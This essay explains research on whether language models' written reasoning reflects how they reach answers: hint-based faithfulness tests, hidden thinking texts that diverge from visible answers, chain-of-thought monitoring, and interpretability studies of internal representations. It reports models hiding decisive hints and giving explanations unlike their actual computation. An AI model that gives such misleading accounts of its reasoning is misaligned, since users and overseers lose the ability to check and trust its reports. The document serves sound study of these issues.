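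Unfamiliar ideas can still be learnable. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the program's activations for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were poorly represented in human games and that another version of the program could learn from examples.

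Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new ones. Nobody had explained the concepts to them in words, so whatever they learned must have come from the examples. But the evidence is weak, because there were only four players and no comparison group. The researchers had also already discarded the concepts that the other program couldn't learn, so some of AlphaZero's methods may be beyond even a grandmaster.

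In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After programs like AlphaGo appeared, the players made markedly better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. The researchers used a Go program to judge the moves, so some of the improvement may mean only that people now play more like the programs.

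Go and chess players can try a machine's strange move in a hundred games and see whether it wins. Many users of machine advice can't test it this way. For example, a bank that refuses a loan on a program's strange advice never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

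## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

People who can't test a machine's advice by trying it may still be able to read the model's written reasoning, but that text may not show how the model reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers whose systems or data used written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

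Written reasoning can come before an answer without having produced it. To check whether it did, researchers plant hints in the questions or change the written steps.

### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. She asks the same question in a fresh conversation, but adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C." If the model now answers C, the hint very probably caused the change, since nothing else in the question is different. She then checks whether the written reasoning for C mentions the professor.

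Suppose she does this with 100 questions, and the answer moves to the hinted option in 40 of them. She sets aside the other 60, because the text didn't need to mention a hint that didn't change the answer. If 10 of the remaining 40 texts mention the hint, the model scores 25 percent. The other 30 texts give other reasons for the wrong answer, and a reader couldn't tell that the professor had influenced it.

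The score doesn't show how often readers would be misled, because that also depends on how often hints change the model's answer. A model that switched its answer only 4 times and never mentioned the hint would score 0 percent, but it would mislead readers in 4 cases instead of 30.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that they compared similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers to the sample questions in the prompt. These features affected the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

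In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 percent. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate that an explanation was complete.

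Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The answer moved to the hinted option in 10,276 runs, a minority of the total. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the written reasoning in each of these runs relied on the hint, and it did in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

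These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the tests, and that his judge accepted a wider range of texts as mentioning the hint.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young also tried a second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as a mention. A panel of three language models then judged only the texts without a match. The two methods gave these rates:

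| What the hint claimed | Claude as judge | Phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

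The gap is especially large for the professor. Claude's instructions were to decide whether the text depended on the hint, not just whether it mentioned it. Many texts therefore probably named the professor but presented the answer as the result of independent work. Their readers would learn that the professor had an opinion, but not that it determined the answer.

All these hints pointed to wrong answers, and models may be even less likely to mention helpful ones. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. The model may mention a misleading hint because it conflicts with the rest of the working. If so, tests with misleading hints could overstate how fully written reasoning reports influences that are harder to notice.

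### What the visible answer leaves out

Reasoning models often produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examines whether a hint that appears in the thinking text also appears in the answer. He used the same models and questions, but counted a case as influenced whenever the model chose the hinted wrong answer, even if it would have made that mistake without the hint, which gave 10,506 cases.

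A program searched both texts for words connected with the hint. For the professor, it looked for "professor", "expert" or "authority". Young calls it divergence when such a word appears in the thinking text but not in the answer. This happened in 55.4 percent of cases:

| | Answer contains a hint word | Answer contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text contains a hint word | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text contains none | 0.5% | 11.8% |

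In a divergent case, the thinking text might mention a leaked answer key, while the answer shown to the user justifies C by the laws of chemistry. Divergence rates ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across models. None of the 819 visible answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B contained a hint word, although 93.0 percent of its thinking texts did.

The 55.4 percent figure is not a rate of unfaithfulness. The thinking texts typically run to thousands of tokens, so any given word is more likely to appear in them. Some of the words on the list, such as "source" and "pattern", could also appear for unrelated reasons, and the search missed paraphrases. The result is still a problem for anyone who reads only the answer, as most users probably do. Some companies don't offer the full thinking text. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that OpenAI hid the thinking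 text of its model o1 and sometimes showed a cleaned-up summary instead.

### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any written account has to leave out most of a model's computation. On questions that require combining several facts, they found that many of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models.

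How serious an omission is depends partly on how close the decision was, but the hint test scores close and clear cases the same. Suppose the considerations for B and C are almost evenly balanced, and the professor's opinion tips the answer to C. The text may then give a fair account of the case for C and omit only the professor's opinion. If the evidence strongly favours B, however, a text that argues for C without mentioning the professor must contain a mistake or a weak argument, and most of its support for C is irrelevant.

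But even in the close case, a reader who uses the text to predict what the model would answer without the professor's hint will predict C and be wrong. The argument for legible decisions requires the stated reasons to include whatever decided the answer. A text that leaves out a decisive hint fails this requirement, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Changing the written steps

Written reasoning could also list every relevant fact and still make no difference to the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested for this by cutting a model's reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a lot between tasks, and it also varied with the size of the model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes their finding that, in one family of models, a model with 13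 billion weights depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger ones did. This may be because smaller models can't make good use of the steps and larger ones don't need them.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at the effect of difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. In a maths problem they might change a 2 to a 7. In other questions they might insert a confident false statement or rule out the correct option. The model could ignore the change, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

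The results for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google, were:

| Type of question | Correct without interference | Wrong after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the maths problems, the altered step had little effect on the answers, because the original question was still in the input and the model could take the correct number from it. But on the hardest set, one bad step led to a wrong answer in about two cases out of five.

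Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements in the others, so the questions differed in more than difficulty. To separate the two effects, they also tested false statements in school maths, which led to wrong answers only 6.5 percent of the time, and altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, which did so 64.5 percent of the time. Difficulty evidently mattered much more than the kind of alteration.

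The effect may still be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because a model that gets only 58 percent of a set right might sometimes go wrong on a second attempt even with no alteration. But Jia and Mu found that wrong continuations reused more of the inserted wording than continuations that ignored the alteration, so the altered steps do seem to have caused many of the errors. In a model specially trained in reasoning, fewer of the altered steps led to wrong answers.

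For a reader, this means that an error in the text is a poor guide to the answer on easy questions, because the model may not have used that step. On hard questions an error is more likely to matter, but it may also be harder to find. (Hard here means hard for the model.)

Another way to test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning is to interrupt the model. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a model answer before it had written any reasoning, and again after each sentence of it. With Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, the answer changed during the reasoning in only 32 percent of cases. In the rest, the model would have given the same answer without any written reasoning. After the last change, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens.

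Reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer may still be true. A doctor may recognise measles at a glance and then accurately list the signs she recognised. But text written after the answer is fixed can't have produced it, and a model could write equally fluent text after a hint had fixed the answer. The later text was still of some use. When the researchers cut the reasoning short once the answer seemed stable, they saved about 500 tokens per question but lost 2 percent in accuracy.

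If reasoning decides the answer, opposite answers should come with different reasoning. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents containing false claims. One version of the task introduced the document partway through a conversation, and another included instructions for the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the false claim in one version and rejected it in the other.

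The texts in these pairs were almost as similar as texts that led to the same answer. On a scale where identical texts score 1, they averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for texts about unrelated questions. In one example, a document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that he was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. The first time, it accepted the document's claim, suggesting that another man of that name might be a politician. The second time, it rejected the claim.

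However, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before measuring similarity, and these were the words most likely to show why the two answers differed. One model, GPT-4o, also wrote clearly different reasoning when its answer changed, stating definite facts in one version and writing that it lacked specific knowledge in the other.

### Which step led to which

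Even when the answer depends on the written reasoning, a reader may misjudge which parts matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with simple maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the removed one.

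They then showed 80 people the original reasoning with four sentences marked. Removing only one of the four would change a particular later sentence, and participants had to pick which one. As a clue, they saw how the changed sentence would begin. They chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, a difference of about two correct answers over 50 questions. Nobody got more than 48 percent right. Training in science or technology didn't help, and neither did spending longer on a question.

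Agreement among participants did not reliably indicate the correct answer. On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40 percent of those questions.

In one problem, the model has to work out how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. A later sentence in its reasoning, "Each sprint is 60 meters", depended on the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than on an earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres. When the filler sentence was missing, the model began the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

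This happens because the model can read the figure of 60 metres in the question itself and doesn't need it repeated. The filler sentence affects what the model writes next, but probably not the answer. In another problem, removing a sentence changed "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" to a sentence beginning "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", which is also a step towards the same number.

The experiment therefore shows that people can't tell which sentence shaped the next one, though they may still understand the argument for the answer. The problems were also easy enough that the models solved them every time, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that written steps matter least on problems like these. People might do better on problems where the answer depends on the written steps.

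They were also right much more often for DeepSeek-R1 (37.8 percent) than for Qwen3-32B (20.9 percent, which is worse than guessing). The sentences that looked important to readers may have been ones that Qwen didn't need.

The result still matters to anyone who uses the written reasoning to check an answer. A reader who finds a mistake has to judge whether the conclusion depends on it, and these participants were poor at making such judgments.

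### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Models usually give better answers when they write reasoning first. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of the reasoning is what helps by training small models to find a path through a maze. They chose mazes because a program can check every step, which is not possible with reasoning in ordinary English.

The written steps came from A*, a standard search method. For each square it might visit, A* calculates:

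estimated length of the path = steps taken so far + steps left to the goal if there were no walls

A* then explores the square with the lowest estimate, repeating this until it reaches the goal. The researchers recorded each square that A* considered or finished exploring. They trained one model on mazes with only the correct paths, and a second that also received the record of the search for each maze. For a third model, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

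| What the model learned from | Correct paths | Correct paths that came with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct paths and matching records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Correct paths and records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The third model wrote out a search that had nothing to do with the maze it was given, then gave a correct path slightly more often than the second model did. In a similar comparison with cave-like mazes, the gap was much larger, at 89.1 percent against 56.2 percent. Reading the third model's steps would not have shown anyone how it found the path.

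It is not clear why irrelevant steps help. The researchers suggest that they help because their form is consistent. Another possibility is that each extra token, whatever it is, gives the model another pass through its layers and so more computation. Either way, better accuracy does not show that the model uses the steps as a reader would.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about what large language models do. The maze models had about 380 million weights, a tiny number by current standards, and were trained only on mazes. One of them wrote irrelevant steps because the researchers had trained it to. Large models learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which reasons are usually related to conclusions. The model trained on matching records wrote valid ones for nearly all of its correct paths, so models can also write meaningful steps.

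The team also tried the same three kinds of training on Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, and found largely consistent results. They warn that the results are hard to interpret because they couldn't inspect the model's earlier training.

Another result may be more relevant to large models because it involves a kind of training that developers commonly use. The researchers trained the maze models further, rewarding correct paths regardless of the steps. For the model that had learned from matching records of cave-like mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. This shows that a model can become more accurate while its written steps become less reliable. The training doesn't always have this effect, since there was no such fall on the other type of maze.

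Kambhampati and colleagues, several of whom worked on the maze experiments, conclude that people should stop calling these texts "thinking". When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", they argue, a reader pictures a sudden insight, but the model has only added one more token to its input. They dispute that the text leads to the answer in a way that a reader can follow and trust, but they accept that the tokens help the model and leave open whether its reasoning resembles a person's. The maze experiments show that the connection between text and answer can fail completely, but Jia and Mu's results suggest that on hard problems the content of the text often affects the answer.

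### Informative without being faithful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can contain useful evidence even when it is unreliable as an explanation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests treating the reasoning less as an account of how the model reached its answer and more as a scratchpad. If a model needs the scratchpad to do something, signs of what it did should appear there.

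METR considers the usual hint tests a poor way to check whether the written reasoning produced the answer, because a model can understand a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR therefore made the hints harder. One was an email that gave the target answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser, so the model had to solve the brainteaser to use the hint.

METR gave these clues to three models along with maths problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so lucky guesses were very unlikely. If a model got the right answer with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

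METR also used a more generous standard than the hint test. A text passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step in working it out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 to the result, and answers 23. The text passes the generous standard because it shows the whole calculation, even though it fails the hint test by giving a false account of where the idea came from.

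The model needed written reasoning to understand the clue in 21,272 cases, and METR found only three in which that reasoning plausibly failed the generous standard. Under the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

METR then tested whether another language model, OpenAI's o3, could tell from the texts when a model had used a clue, without seeing the clue. o3 detected 99.3 percent of the cases in which a model had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2 percent of the cases in which a model had solved the problem without one. Even when the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning, o3 detected their use about 99 percent of the time.

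Even a detector this good can raise many false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model uses a clue in 100 out of 10,000 answers. The detector would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag 3.8 percent of the other 9,900, or about 376. Only about one flagged answer in five would be a real case. That may be acceptable for a developer who can investigate every alarm, but it's less helpful to a user who has to decide about a single answer.

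The maths problems may also have made detection easier. They were too hard for the models, so a text that arrived at the right number without a proper solution would look suspicious. In a loan decision, by contrast, an applicant's name or postcode could influence the answer as easily as the simplest hint. The model could still write a sensible paragraph about income and debts, with no missing calculation to reveal the influence. Written reasoning should therefore be most useful for detecting behaviour that takes several steps to work out, and least useful for detecting a simple bias.

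METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore. The prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often than they normally would.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. People or other programs can search the text for signs that a model is about to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this opportunity is fragile because developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training, or by building models that do more of their intermediate work in activations instead of words.

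DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, almost entirely by rewarding correct answers, and its reasoning became hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The company used additional data and filtering to make the released version more readable, but this did not necessarily make the text a more accurate account of how the model reached its answers. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

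## How far the inner workings resemble human thought

When a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how it reached an answer, researchers can examine its activations instead. What they find may resemble human thought in some ways and not in others. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that we can describe anything that processes information at three levels: what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the material that carries it out. His example was a cash register. Two registers that add up prices compute the same thing, even if one adds decimal digits from right to left and the other adds in binary. Either procedure can run on metal wheels or on transistors.

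Someone who says a machine reasons as people do might mean that it gets the same results, follows the same steps, or runs on something like a brain. The steps matter most to a person who wants to check the machine, because different procedures go wrong in different ways. For example, a pupil who adds 36 and 59 in columns and forgets to carry the one gets 85, while a pupil who counts up from 36 on her fingers and loses count is more likely to get 94 or 96.

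### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, does this sum when it answers without written steps. They trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute's activity breaks down into "features", each of which responds to something a person can often name, such as a number ending in 6. The team traced which features strengthened which others, then changed some of them in the original model to see whether the answer changed as expected.

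Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Later features combined the estimate with the last digit, and the model answered 95.

Combining an estimate of a sum with its exact last digit gives the right answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the true sum is 95, an estimate that places it between 87 and 97 is good enough, because only one number in that range ends in 5. But if the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and if it were 101, the nearest would be 105. We would therefore expect a system that adds this way to be ten too high or ten too low when it makes mistakes, whereas a pupil who forgets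 to carry is always too low.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the paths the researchers traced inside the model do not follow it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and separately learned to do sums by having to predict the answers. People misreport their reasons too, as the shoppers with the identical stockings did, but a teacher who relied on the model's explanation would still look for mistakes in the wrong place.

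Each path has a human counterpart, since adults remember that 6 and 9 make 15 and can also estimate a total. But few people would do both at once and combine the results.

### From Dallas to Austin, and a planned rhyme

The same team also found steps that look much more familiar. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently used Texas as an intermediate step, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route.

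In another test, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word, and it went on to write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This suggests that it planned the rhyme rather than looking for one at the end of the line, even though a language model produces one token at a time. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and also changed the words leading up to it, much as a poet would.

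The substitute network reproduces the original model only approximately, leaves part of the calculation unexplained, and does not explain how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw on. Lindsey and colleagues gained a satisfying understanding of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. Their method may succeed most often when people can name the model's steps, in which case the published examples would make the model look more human than it is.

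### Reading activations as words

In July 2026 some of the same researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which describes another method, this one for finding thoughts that a model could report if asked. The method is based on the idea that if part of an activation represents spiders in a form the model can put into words, then strengthening that part slightly should make the word "spider" more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

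Let h(ℓ, t) be the list of numbers that layer ℓ produces for token t. A tiny change to this list spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's lists for token t and for every later token t′. A table called the Jacobian gives the size of each resulting change for every unit of the original one. The researchers averaged these tables over pairs of tokens in a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ from t onwards

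To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table and then apply the model's own final step:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t)))

Here norm rescales the list, W holds the weights the model uses to score every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ) and applies the final step directly to the middle layers.

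Averaging across texts distinguishes patterns that generally make a word more likely from those that do so only in a particular text. Suppose that strengthening pattern A by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03 in one text and lowers it by 0.03 in another, while strengthening pattern B by the same amount raises it by 0.02 in both. The average change in score per unit of strengthening is 0 for A and 2 for B, so the lens would link only B with "spider".

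Every token has a pattern of this kind in each layer. At any point in a text, only about 25 of the patterns are active beyond what chance would produce. The "J-space", as Gurnee and colleagues call it, is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these patterns. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they show the next token. In the layers between, the readouts often contain words for things that appear in neither the input nor the output.

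### Changing a spider into an ant

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" patterns the activations contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with one unspoken step like this, replacing the step with a random alternative led both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5 to give the answer that matched the alternative 70 percent of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54 percent of the time.

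The "spider" pattern might already contain some of the pattern for "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. The team tested this by swapping either the unspoken step or the answer at different layers. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer, as they should if the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

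The researchers also checked whether any other representation of a spider inside the model would have worked as well. They built a pattern for each unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging activations over questions that implied that step. They split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer to match in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the part outside changed it in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers kept that part from influencing the J-space further on.

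The method also shows the order of steps that the model doesn't write out. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A person would go through the same numbers. This is consistent with what Lindsey and colleagues found about 36 + 59, because the lens shows the intermediate results but not how the model calculates them. The model could still have got from 4 and 17 to 21 by combining an estimate with a last digit. It can therefore reach the same intermediate results as a person while calculating them in an unfamiliar way.

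One pattern can also serve several purposes. When the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "France" with the one for "China", its answers about the capital, the language and the continent changed to match. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this example as evidence of a single shared representation. The swaps worked less reliably in a wider test. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the right new answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst. The model may handle small numbers somewhere else, or the patterns for number words may not match the form in which it uses numbers.

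### What the model does without the J-space

In the most revealing experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question about it:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
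| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the model's answers to almost every question about the language, but had little effect on its ability to continue the passage or notice the inserted sentence. The model uses the fact that the text is Spanish in all of these tasks, but only some of them depend on the representation of that fact in the J-space. Similarly, a bilingual speaker can keep speaking Spanish without having to tell herself which language she is using.

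A model also tracks things that a human reader ignores. To predict where a line of text will break, it needs a count of the characters already in the line. When the model was only continuing a passage, this count did not appear in the J-space, and changing the patterns for numbers did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the count appeared, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

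The team then removed the J-space more generally by deleting the ten most active patterns at each token, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that required an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, recognise an ungrammatical sentence, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

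The model's performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold the results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that written steps matter more on hard questions.

The researchers describe tasks that survive these changes as automatic and those that don't as flexible. But performance on trivia questions also fell sharply, although they list recalling a single fact among the automatic tasks. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic tasks don't need it true by definition. Their better evidence comes from experiments like the one with the Spanish passage, in which they predicted beforehand which answers would change.

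### Comparison with the human workspace

Gurnee and colleagues based their search on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised systems in the brain work in parallel and outside awareness. One finds the edges of objects, for example, and another keeps the body upright. Information becomes conscious, according to the theory, when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, where the other systems can use it. A driver may brake for a cyclist before she consciously sees him. Once she is conscious of him, she can also describe him, remember him and decide to give him more room.

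Anthropic invited two of the theory's leading proponents to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They see clear parallels in the model's ability to report the contents of the J-space, use them for many purposes and do routine work without them. They are impressed that nobody designed the model this way. They think a workspace may be a general solution for any system that has to chain its reasoning and reuse the results.

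Dehaene and Naccache also suggested tests from research on people, some of which the Anthropic team then ran. In one, a passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country or a different one. Deleting "France" from the early part of the workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the role of the prefrontal cortex in holding back a habitual response.

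Gurnee and colleagues found another weakness that resembles a human one. They told the model to ignore a concept while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The concept entered the J-space less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have the same difficulty when they try not to think of a white bear.

Dehaene and Naccache are more cautious about how information gets into the workspace. In the brain, a stimulus that is just strong enough sets off, after about a quarter of a second, a sudden burst of activity that amplifies itself and spreads widely. A slightly weaker one produces a small response that dies away. They call the sudden burst ignition, and write that it "remains to be fully demonstrated" in the model.

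Anthropic's researchers looked for something like ignition in Claude by giving it sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a mathematical blend of two countries' names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other. This resembles the all-or-nothing choice that ignition produces, but it is unclear whether the model's limits are like those of people. Dehaene and Naccache would like to see a test in which an image gradually becomes clearer.

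The J-space also seems larger than the human workspace, with about 25 active patterns compared to the roughly three or four things people can hold in mind, but many of those patterns belong to one idea. For example, a list that begins with "shark" quickly activates "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the researchers used lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

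Other differences are harder to explain away:

- The brain sustains a thought by passing signals back and forth between regions. In a model, signals travel through the layers in one direction only, although it can continue its work at the next token.
- The brain probably has special cells with long connections for its workspace. The J-space consists of patterns spread over the same units that do everything else.
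- A model has no body that occupies a place and feels pleasure or pain.
- It keeps no lasting memory of events, because a conversation does not change its weights.

Within one conversation, a language model has better access to its past than a person does. It can draw on its activations for any earlier token, whereas people lose most of what was in their minds a few seconds ago.

### Replications and criticism

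Anthropic built the models, ran the experiments and chose the commentators. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged drafts with the team, and Dehaene used Claude to help with his first draft. Evidence from models built by others is therefore especially valuable.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), an invited commentary, reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese open-weight model. The reviewer is convinced that models have some internal space in which they store intermediate results, and finds the multi-step arithmetic and the planned rhymes particularly persuasive. On some of the Qwen questions, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so the evidence that the unspoken step came before the answer was weaker than in Claude. The reviewer also suspects that some of the more detailed claims about the space may not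 hold for other models, and takes no strong position on whether it is like a global workspace.

The review offers a reason why training might produce such a space. When a model processes the name Michael Jordan, nothing may yet indicate whether the text will go on to mention his sport or his city, so the model retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and many other facts at once. Many later parts of the network may need any of these facts. If they all use "basketball" in the same form, the model doesn't have to learn a separate connection for each use. This explains the efficiency of a shared format without assuming anything about consciousness.

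Other groups have started using the lens. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 to detect written reasoning that did not match the models' internal processing. Averaged over five sets of questions, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 74.9 percent for Qwen3 and 73.7 percent for Llama, compared with 65.5 and 64.4 percent for the best rival methods and 50 percent for guessing. So the readouts contain useful information in models that Anthropic didn't make, but the study did not test whether those models have a workspace. A programmer has also rebuilt the lens from its description and run it on small models on a single Mac, in a project called *JLence*, so checking the claims does not require a large laboratory.

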